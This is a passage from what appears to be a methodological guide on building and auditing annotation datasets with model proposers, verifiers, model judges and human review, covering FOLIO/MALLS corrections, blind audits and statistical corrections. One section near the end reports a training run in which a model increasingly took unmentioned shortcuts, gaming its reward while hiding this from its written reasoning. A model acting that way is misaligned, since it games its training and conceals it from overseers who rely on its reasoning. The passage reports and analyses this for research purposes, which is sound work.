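People can also review only the items on which two models differ, as Yi did with fields in the medical directories. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a dataset of reasoning about audio clips, two language models judged every reasoning step, and the researchers divided the solutions into three groups. If the models agreed on every step and on the types of error, people only spot-checked the solution. If they differed slightly, people reviewed and corrected it. If they differed a lot, someone first checked whether the solution was worth annotating and discarded it if the reasoning was poor or the steps were badly divided. This saves time, but discarding solutions may also remove some of the hardest items.

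In the spot-check, two people agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on their type more than 85% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' agreement was reliable, but a more useful figure would be how often the two people found the models wrong.

Reviewers who check only the items where two models disagree will miss any item where both make the same mistake. Suppose the first model is wrong on 40% of the items, and the second gives the same wrong answer on a quarter of those. Even a perfect reviewer who reads every disagreement will find only three quarters of the first model's errors, and 10% of the dataset will stay wrong.

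*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) also reviewed only items on which models had disagreed with the dataset's labels. Many of the labels on these 46 items were wrong. Counting the models' answers as correct in those cases would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the researchers called that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the items on which the model and the label agreed. They suspected that the model and the label were rarely both wrong, and could have tested this by checking a random sample of the agreed items.

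An explanation project can compare model outputs for each part of a record separately and have annotators review the parts where the models disagree. If two models both label a road sign as edited but only one draws a box around the altered lettering, an annotator can review the boxes and skip the label.

### Routing by a verifier: FOLIO and MALLS

A verifier is a model that judges another model's proposal or an existing annotation. SAM 3's verifiers, for instance, learned from people's earlier decisions to accept or reject masks. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of using a verifier to choose what people review.

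FOLIO and MALLS pair English text with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every student attends a school". Each FOLIO problem has a short story, a conclusion, and a natural language inference label relating the two. MALLS consists of single sentences with formulas written by GPT-4. Its makers reserved 1,000 of them as a test set, which they described as human-checked.

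Two reviewers with training in logic checked the 275 records in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in the MALLS test set. Each reviewed half of the records, then cross-checked the other half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO records and 7% of the MALLS records, they disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, and they settled these cases by discussion.

They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO records and 42% of the MALLS records, so the earlier human check of MALLS had missed many errors. One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its formula reversed this to mean that every relaxing vacation includes both. Most of the errors, like this one, had valid notation but the wrong meaning, so a syntax checker would not have found them.

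FOLIO's figure would look better if it were calculated per sentence, because a story of about six sentences counts as wrong if any sentence is wrong. If each wrong story had only one bad sentence, about 82% of the sentences would be right. The reviewers also corrected the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions.

With the corrected FOLIO formulas, Gemma 4 31B's lead over Qwen3-30B grew from about 3 points to about 16. Gemma's score rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and Qwen's from 47.5% to 58.5%. The models also received a corrected list of symbols, which may account for part of the gain, but the errors in the original formulas had clearly masked much of Gemma's advantage.

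Brunello and colleagues then tested how much of this review a verifier could have made unnecessary. A model labeled each sentence and formula pair "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (uncertain or ambiguous). Unless the label was "yes", the model also proposed a new formula, which replaced the old one. A simulated reviewer then checked the records in a fixed order, starting with garbled outputs, followed by those labeled "?", "no" and "yes". The table shows how many records the reviewer had to check before 90% of the dataset was correct.

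| Starting point and order | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's own translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original formulas after Gemma's verdicts and corrections, most doubtful first | 20% | 5% |

Routing accounts for only part of this saving. Before human review, Gemma's translations were right 74% of the time on FOLIO and 86% on MALLS, compared with about 58% for the original formulas. On MALLS, better drafts alone cut the share of records reviewed from 76% to 29%. A project with an old dataset should therefore consider having a current model redraft it before asking people to repair it.

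The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake. A reviewer who checked records in random order and caught 80% of the errors in them would have to check about 96% of the original FOLIO records to reach the same accuracy. This reviewer would also have to check more records with guidance, though the study doesn't show how many more.

The verifier has to be good. Even with each model's best prompt, people had to review 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and 40% and 30% when it was Qwen3-30B. Gemma did well because it marked only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas as wrong. It marked about half of the records as correct, and more than 97% of those were.

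Telling Gemma to be skeptical made the routing worse, and so did a checklist of properties to verify. Reviewing the longest sentences or formulas first worked much worse than following the verdicts. The researchers also ran the verifiers on 213 records that instructors had already validated, and the unnecessary corrections lowered accuracy by at most 5%. They recommend a small trial before using the method on a new dataset or with a new model.

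### When more review won't help

The FOLIO reviewers also marked 51% of the MALLS sentences as ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. Routing sends many such items to people, but reviewers can't identify a single right answer for them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a small test to estimate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity. Two new annotators label a sample with the same instructions as the model, and the researchers compare both sets of labels with the reference labels. If people are wrong at a rate $h$ and the model at a rate $m$, the method attributes

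$$\frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

to the task and the remainder to the model. With people wrong on 10% of the items and the model on 20%, the task accounts for 6.7 points and the model for 13.3. On ordered scales, the method does this separately for labels that are one step off and for those further away, which usually do more damage.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. If people and the model are each wrong on 10% of the items, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whether the two make the same mistakes or different ones. Checking which items both got wrong would be more informative. Still, if trained annotators make nearly as many errors as the model, writing a clearer guideline or accepting several answers per item will probably help more than another round of review.

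### What human work adds to training data

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of people improving model-written data with very little editing. The researchers started from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. They picked pairs on which a classifier's confidence had fluctuated during training, grouped each with four similar ones and had GPT-3 write new pairs on the same pattern. A filter kept the half of the new pairs on which the classifier's confidence fluctuated most. Two crowdworkers then labelled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it.

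A classifier trained on 103,000 WANLI pairs beat one trained on 393,000 MultiNLI pairs on all eight outside tests. It scored 89.3% against 78.1% on a test that targets superficial word overlap, and the smallest gains were just under 2 points. Adding MultiNLI to the WANLI training data lowered accuracy on seven of the eight tests.

Only 3.5% of the final pairs contain a human revision, partly because the researchers kept a revision only if both workers had made one. In pilots, workers who revised freely had often reintroduced the stock patterns the project was trying to avoid. The workers' labels mattered more than their revisions. The researchers had prompted GPT-3 for equal numbers of the three labels, but people labeled only 15% of the pairs as contradictions. Even if every discarded pair had been an intended contradiction, people must have changed the intended label of at least one pair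 in nine. The researchers did not test the selection method and the human labels separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from people.

Human effort can also go into the explanations. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added explanations to 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from HealthFC. Some were the datasets' own human-written explanations, and four language models generated the others. The researchers then tested four small classifiers trained on the explanations and three larger language models that received them only in the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using no explanation.

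| Classifier and dataset | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained models, e-SNLI | +29.0 | +8.3 to +19.4 |
| Small trained models, HealthFC | +2.7 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Larger models, e-SNLI | +15.5 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| Larger models, HealthFC | −9.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

Human-written explanations were clearly better for e-SNLI, and model-written ones were slightly better for HealthFC. But the e-SNLI result may exaggerate the value of human writing. The researchers told the models not to hint at the label, whereas the human explanations in e-SNLI typically give it away, for example by saying that a person who is standing cannot be sitting. The classifiers also received an explanation with each test item, which they wouldn't have in normal use, so the experiment measures how much useful information the explanations contain, not whether training on them makes a model better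 at items without explanations.

For plain labels, human work can add very little. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained four small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They compared human labels with GPT-5.2's and tested active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks the items expected to improve the classifier most and people label them. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

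| Training labels | Reported cost | Macro-F1 across the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, active learning | $44 | 0.703–0.714 |
| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as the same number of human labels, or better. Using all 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels gave better results on three of the four classifiers. Active learning had no reliable advantage over choosing items at random, possibly because a model had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration.

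The reported costs overstate how expensive the human training labels were. The study divides its total of $416 evenly among 5,000 comments, but the 1,200 test comments received three to six judgements each, while the training comments received only one. If the total is divided by judgement instead, the 3,800 training labels cost about $194, which is seven times the cost of GPT-5.2's full set rather than eleven times.

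GPT-5.2's success also depended on people revising the guidelines. In a pilot with a single broad question, people hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.175), so the researchers asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 received the same two questions. With the broad question, it had labelled 30% of the comments hostile instead of 22%, often because they combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone.

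Training on model labels also made later mistakes harder to find. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. For classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, the share was 11% to 30%, so a project that reviews only low-confidence items would miss more of the errors.

These results suggest spending human time first on the guidelines and the test set, and then on training data where a trial shows that human work improves it. Few explanation projects have run such a trial. AIGI-Holmes did not, and human-suggested corrections made up only 3% to 4% of its preference pairs.

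### Extending a few expert labels

When expert time is scarce, experts can label a few items, and a classifier trained on their labels can label the rest. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DECODE* with 16,384 features of a language model, which are patterns in its internal activity. Other models had written descriptions of what each feature responds to. The experts judged whether a description was right and, if not, whether the description or the feature itself was at fault.

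Three experts each spent about two hours assigning final categories to 85 to 106 features by hand. At that pace, labelling all the features would take one person about 360 hours. Classifiers extended each expert's decisions to the remaining features. The researchers then compared the results with reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had judged.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
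|---|---|
| Automatic scores only, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert's own labels | 0.60–0.65 |
| Labels extended from one expert | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert's own and extended labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Three experts' labels pooled | 0.62 |

The extended labels were so poor that a whole session with an expert was barely better than using no expert. This was a hard test, because the reference set consists of the ambiguous features that the system deliberately showed experts. The classifiers may have done better on ordinary features. But some rare categories had as few as two examples, too few to establish the category's boundaries.

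Pooling helped mainly by replacing extended labels with ones an expert had given by hand. This added a net 158 correct labels over the three sessions, while majority voting on features several experts had judged added only 9. For a similar task, it would be better to have experts label different items and overlap only on a sample or on doubtful cases.

The study also has some evidence of anchoring. One expert read the models' shared descriptions before looking at the examples and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two looked at the examples first and had no such reversals. The reference labels could have a similar bias, since the researcher who settled them had consulted a model's reasons.

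### Model judges and persuasive rationales

Replacing human reviewers with model judges is risky for an explanation dataset because the judge reads an argument for the answer it is supposed to check. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

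| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A chain of reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as arguments designed to persuade did. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when those answers came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they came with filler text.

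On average, the explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong. Judges accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A project that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

If the flag in the budget example came from the judges' average verdicts on answers with a chain of reasoning, about 31% of the items would still be wrong, compared with 12.8% for the flag assumed there. If it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, one of two judges that the explanations did not make more lenient overall, the figure would be about 20%. Because the judge makes this much difference, a project should test candidate judges on wrong answers with convincing rationales.

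Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave only limited and inconsistent protection. A project can hide the rationale while the judge checks the label, as it would for a human annotator, but these judges still missed more than half of the wrong answers that way. It can also have the judge rate items on a scale, then rank them and send a fixed share of the lowest-rated ones to people. This may help because a judge that becomes more lenient towards every answer may still rank the worst ones last.

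## Testing the finished dataset

A model judge that accepts well-argued wrong answers can't certify a finished dataset. The verdicts people gave while building it can't either, because those people had usually seen the model's proposals, and a routing rule had often chosen which items they saw. Measuring the error rate requires a new sample of records, checked by readers who didn't help build the dataset.

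### A blind audit

An audit can run as follows:

1. The project freezes the dataset and draws records at random from all of it, including those that no person has reviewed.
2. Annotators who had no part in building the dataset see each item without its record. They choose a label, mark the evidence and write a short reason. Their answers form a human-only control.
3. The same annotators then see the recorded label, localisation and rationale, and check whether each cited detail is there, whether the claim about it is true and whether it supports the label. They have to read the rationale to judge it, but the tool has already saved their first answers.
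4. Where a blind answer conflicts with the record, another person decides which is right without knowing which is which.

At least two people should annotate part of the control independently, so that their agreement with each other can serve as a baseline for the dataset. If they choose the same label on 91% of items and each matches the dataset on 90%, the dataset agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. If each matches the dataset on only 80%, the proposals may have improved the labels or made them worse, and the fourth step shows which.

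Suppose the audit finds errors in 12 of 300 records. The error rate is 4%, and the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times 0.96}{300}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points in either direction. For rare errors the range is really lopsided, and a more accurate formula (Wilson's) gives 2.3% to 6.9%.

If the audit finds no errors, the formula above gives a margin of zero, even though the unchecked records may contain errors. The project can instead set an upper limit at the error rate that would give a sample of 300 records only a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving $(1-p)^{300}=0.05$ gives a limit of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation.

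These margins depend on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 300 records give about the same precision for a dataset of a million as for one of 10,000. Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. A category that makes up a tenth of the dataset will have about 30 records in the sample, and finding no errors in those 30 only puts an upper bound of about 10% on the category's error rate.

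The sample also has to include unreviewed items. In the budget example, reviewing the flagged items twice left 3.4% of them wrong, while 10% of the unflagged items stayed wrong. Auditing only the reviewed items would give an error rate of 3.4%, when the rate for the whole dataset is 7.4%.

Auditors make mistakes too. If 2% of the records are wrong, and auditors catch 80% of those but also reject 3% of the good records, they will report an error rate of about 4.5%. Nearly two thirds of the errors they report would be false alarms, so someone has to confirm each reported error. If an audit finds 12 bad records in a sample of 300, correcting them doesn't change the rest of the dataset, so the error rate published with the release should still be 4%.

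### Annotators who secretly use models

A human-only control doesn't work if the annotators paste the items into a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had crowdworkers summarise medical abstracts, then looked for model-written text and checked keystrokes for pasting. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, the estimate was about 30% when workers had no instructions about models. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made copying harder.

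*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of its online participants admitted to using a model to answer open-ended survey questions. The true share could be higher, since people may under-report this. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing them no longer shows that a person is answering.

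Annotators who secretly use models to write their control answers bias the audit towards approval. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and a third of the control answers come from models that repeat the proposer's mistakes. Even if all the other control answers are correct, the audit will find an error rate of only 6.7%.

Blocking paste and logging keystrokes helps with written answers, but not against someone who retypes a chatbot's text. Having people work in a supervised room is a stronger remedy, and it is practical when the control is small. At two minutes each, 300 items take 10 hours, which a few people can split between them.

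### Correcting a model judge with a small human sample

A model can judge every record cheaply, but its mistakes don't cancel out. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automatic labels with a person's labels on 900 model-written answers to factual questions. Two people who both labelled 300 of the answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. The automatic methods agreed much less with the person's labels, and many erred mostly in one direction. A typical error was to mark a correct answer false because it added a true detail missing from the short reference answer. This happens when the judge checks whether the reference supports every claim. Prompting the judge to check factual correctness reduced the problem for most combinations of judge and answering model.

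When a judge is too harsh or too lenient on average, a small human sample can measure the bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge accepts a rationale and 0 if not, and let $H$ be the same for a person. With $N$ rationales that the judge has scored and a random $m$ that people have scored too, the estimated share of acceptable rationales is

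$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(J_j-H_j)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 92% of 10,000 rationales. In a random sample of 300 it accepts 276, also 92%, but people accept only 256. They reject 24 that the judge accepted and accept 4 that it rejected. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 7 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the full dataset is 85%.

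Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. It can be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{d-b^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the judge's acceptance rate, $d$ is how often the judge and people disagree (28 in 300) and $b$ is the judge's average bias (20 in 300). The margin comes to 3.4 points, compared with 4.0 for the human sample alone. Without any correction, the judge's figure would be 92%, give or take half a point, a very precise wrong answer.

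The judge's 10,000 verdicts replace only about 110 human ones, since people would have to check about 410 rationales to reach a margin of 3.4 points without the judge. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, adjusts the judge's overall pass rate for how often it recognises good and bad rationales. By the formulas in the same paper, this method also gives an estimate of 85%, but with a margin of 5.9 points. That margin is wider than the one from the human checks alone, because the sample has only 44 bad rationales for measuring how often the judge recognises bad ones.

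*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and people's should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is not worth using. In simulations, using a judge with a value of 0.4 had the same effect as making the human sample about 1.5 times as large, and a value of 0.6 had the same effect as making it 2.3 times as large. The judge in the example has a value of only 0.33, although it agrees with people on 91% of the rationales.

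Judge scores need correction even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good groups using uncorrected judge scores. In one simulation, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to a false difference about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. With ratings on a scale, the risk was often greatest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, probably because even a small bias looks like a reliable difference when the judge has little random error. A project that uses a judge to show that human corrections improved its drafts faces this risk, since the judge may give higher scores just because of the edited style.

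The correction requires people to score a random sample, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each group compared. Developers must also tune the judge's prompt on items outside the 300, because a prompt fitted to those 300 would make the bias look smaller than it is.

If a routing rule picked the items for correction, their verdicts can be used in the test only if the rule was partly random and the project recorded each item's chance of being picked. If people reviewed half of the flagged items and one in twenty of the others, each verdict on a flagged item counts twice and each of the others counts 20 times. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses similar weights to rank models from comparisons that were not picked uniformly at random.

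The corrected figure still reflects the annotators' mistakes. It estimates what they would have accepted if they had read everything, and that includes false claims they would have missed.

### A million images and 2,000 human explanations

*XPlainVerse* contains 530,000 manipulated images, 470,000 real ones and 1.53 million explanations. Models wrote the detailed explanations of manipulated images using the original photograph and the edit instruction. As a check, twelve annotators then wrote their own explanations for 2,000 of the manipulated images, or about 0.4%.

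Two thousand explanations are enough to estimate an error rate. If people had checked that many at random and found 4% wrong, the margin of error would be under one percentage point. But a human-written explanation is a second description of the same picture, not a judgment of whether the first is correct.

The project also had people compare the model's explanations with human-written ones. They preferred the model's detailed explanation 61.8% of the time and the human one 30.0%, with ties making up the rest. The model's text did better on unsupported claims in 47.3% of comparisons, and the human text did better in 27.2%. This is good evidence that readers like the model's explanations at least as much as annotators' explanations. The comparisons don't establish how many of the model's explanations contain a false claim, because the better explanation in a pair can still contain one.

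In the same evaluation, annotators also judged manipulated images that had passed the project's filters. They called these images real 44.9% of the time and manipulated 46.1% of the time, about the same as for genuine photographs. Many of the explanations therefore point to visible evidence in images that didn't look manipulated to people. The annotators who wrote the 2,000 references saw the original alongside the manipulated image, which makes an edit much easier to spot. An audit of this dataset should have people look at the manipulated image alone and check whether each cited detail is there.

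About half of the manipulated images are blurred, compressed or otherwise distorted copies of the others. These copies need their own sample, since a flaw visible in the undistorted version may disappear in the copy.

The human agreement scores given earlier, from ten shared images, are 0.5 for what annotators named as manipulated and 0.44 for the evidence they cited. To compute the scores, a small language model extracts the claims from each explanation and checks whether the other explanation supports them. For example, two people would score 0.44 if one listed four cues, the other listed five, and they had two in common.

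Ten images are too few to estimate how closely people agree across half a million. If the score typically varies by 0.2 from one image to the next, an average over ten images has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true figure for evidence could be from 0.30 to 0.58. A hundred shared images would narrow the margin to 0.04.

The score has the same weakness as the automatic labels that Valjakka and colleagues studied, because it counts a true cue as an error if the other writer didn't mention it. The human figures are still useful as a rough ceiling. On images from familiar generators, the best model trained on the dataset scored 0.46 and 0.37, far below a perfect 1 but close to the human figures of 0.5 and 0.44. It was a trained version of the same model that does the scoring, which may have raised its scores a little. On images from unfamiliar generators, its scores fell to 0.36 and 0.22.

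### Testing whether a model uses the reasons it gives

An audit can show that the rationales are true and support their labels, but testing faithfulness means experimenting on a particular model.

Once an annotator has replaced a false claim about a shadow with a claim about the bright patch, the rationale gives the annotator's reason and is little evidence of why the proposer answered as it did. Human highlights are similar. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) explains that annotators typically mark the words that support a label they already know. After correction, the model worth testing is therefore one trained on the dataset, to see whether it uses the reasons it has learned to write.

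One way to test an explanation is to change the evidence it cites and run the model again. Nguyen and colleagues did this by painting over the cited region and, for comparison, a random one. For the road sign, a tester would repaint the bright patch to match the rest of the sign. The test needs many items because a single unchanged verdict is weak evidence against an explanation. The verdict may also have depended on another feature, such as the snail's flat fill.

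Changes that reverse the correct answer are a more demanding test. Joshi and colleagues used contrast sets, in which people make small changes to an item's meaning, such as turning "one dog" into "three dogs". A model gets credit only if it answers the original and every altered version correctly. For an explanation dataset, the tester would change the fact that the rationale cites and check that both the answer and the rationale change to match.

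The other main test is whether the rationales help people predict the model's behavior. Two groups see a model's past answers, and one group also sees the model's rationales. Both then predict the model's answers to altered items. If the group that saw the rationales predicts no better, the rationales carry no usable information about how the model decides. The items have to be altered because a rationale often reveals the answer to the item it explains.

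Human approval can't replace these experiments. Suppose one detector relies on the bright patch and another on a faint trace across the whole image, but both produce the same sentence about the patch. Even a careful annotator will give the two explanations the same rating.

A project can also test whether the rationales are useful by training a model with and without them. Joshi and colleagues trained small language models to give weight to the words that people had highlighted. This hardly affected accuracy on familiar data but improved it considerably on outside datasets. For the same annotation time, highlights improved accuracy on the outside datasets more than extra labels did. The models are old, but the comparison is easy to repeat. A model can benefit from rationales in training without later reporting its own reasons accurately, so the comparison measures only how useful the rationales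 are.

### When a penalty hides the reasons

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

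Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If that rise applies to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and the acknowledged ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, such words stayed about as common, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

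Google's figures don't measure what training on human preferences does to explanations, because the two kinds of training differ in two ways. Google's run penalized the reasoning the model wrote while working, and the model could lose reward for admitting a shortcut. In the preference pairs described earlier, annotators choose between finished explanations of an item and aren't looking for such admissions.

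If a detector relies on a faint trace across the whole image, an accurate explanation would be vague, and annotators would probably prefer one that cites a visible flaw. Training on those choices would reward the detector for naming flaws whether or not it used them. A project can guard against this by applying preferences only to the final explanation and by repeating the tests with changed evidence before and after training.

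### What to record at release

Later users can repeat these checks only if the release shows how each record was produced. The illustrative record below is for a version of the road sign in which the proposer drafted candidate B and an annotator repaired it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Model name, exact version, settings and date |
| Prompt | Full text, with the label and edit instruction it contained |
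| Draft | The sign's shadow falls the wrong way and its metal edge has an unnatural texture. |
| Edits | Annotator 14 deleted both claims and added the flat fill and the bright patch. |
| Who saw what | Annotator 14 saw the photograph, box and draft. Annotator 22 saw only the photograph before answering. |
| Votes | Bright patch: 3 of 3. Flat fill: 2 of 3. |
| Unresolved | Whether a flat fill is evidence of editing |
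| Reason for review | Two models drew different boxes. |
| Audit | In the random sample. The blind label was "edited". |

The "who saw what" field is the easiest to forget and the hardest to reconstruct. Without it, nobody can tell independent judgements from anchored ones, and two people who approved the same draft seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

The unresolved field keeps later users from treating a split vote as a settled fact. A release should also include the exact questions that annotators and model judges answered, because "Is this supported by the reference?" and "Is this true?" produce different labels.

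Most of Arawjo's reporting checklist for studies with model judges applies to the dataset as a whole. The checklist includes the judge's version and prompt, how the human sample was drawn, how the raters were recruited, how well they agreed with each other and with the judge, and the corrected estimate with its margin of error. Builders of an explanation dataset should also report how they kept annotators from using models and how many planted errors the annotators caught.

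The human-only control belongs in a separate file that the project never uses for training. Anyone comparing models can then score them against labels that no proposer has influenced, so no model gets an inflated score from answers it helped write.
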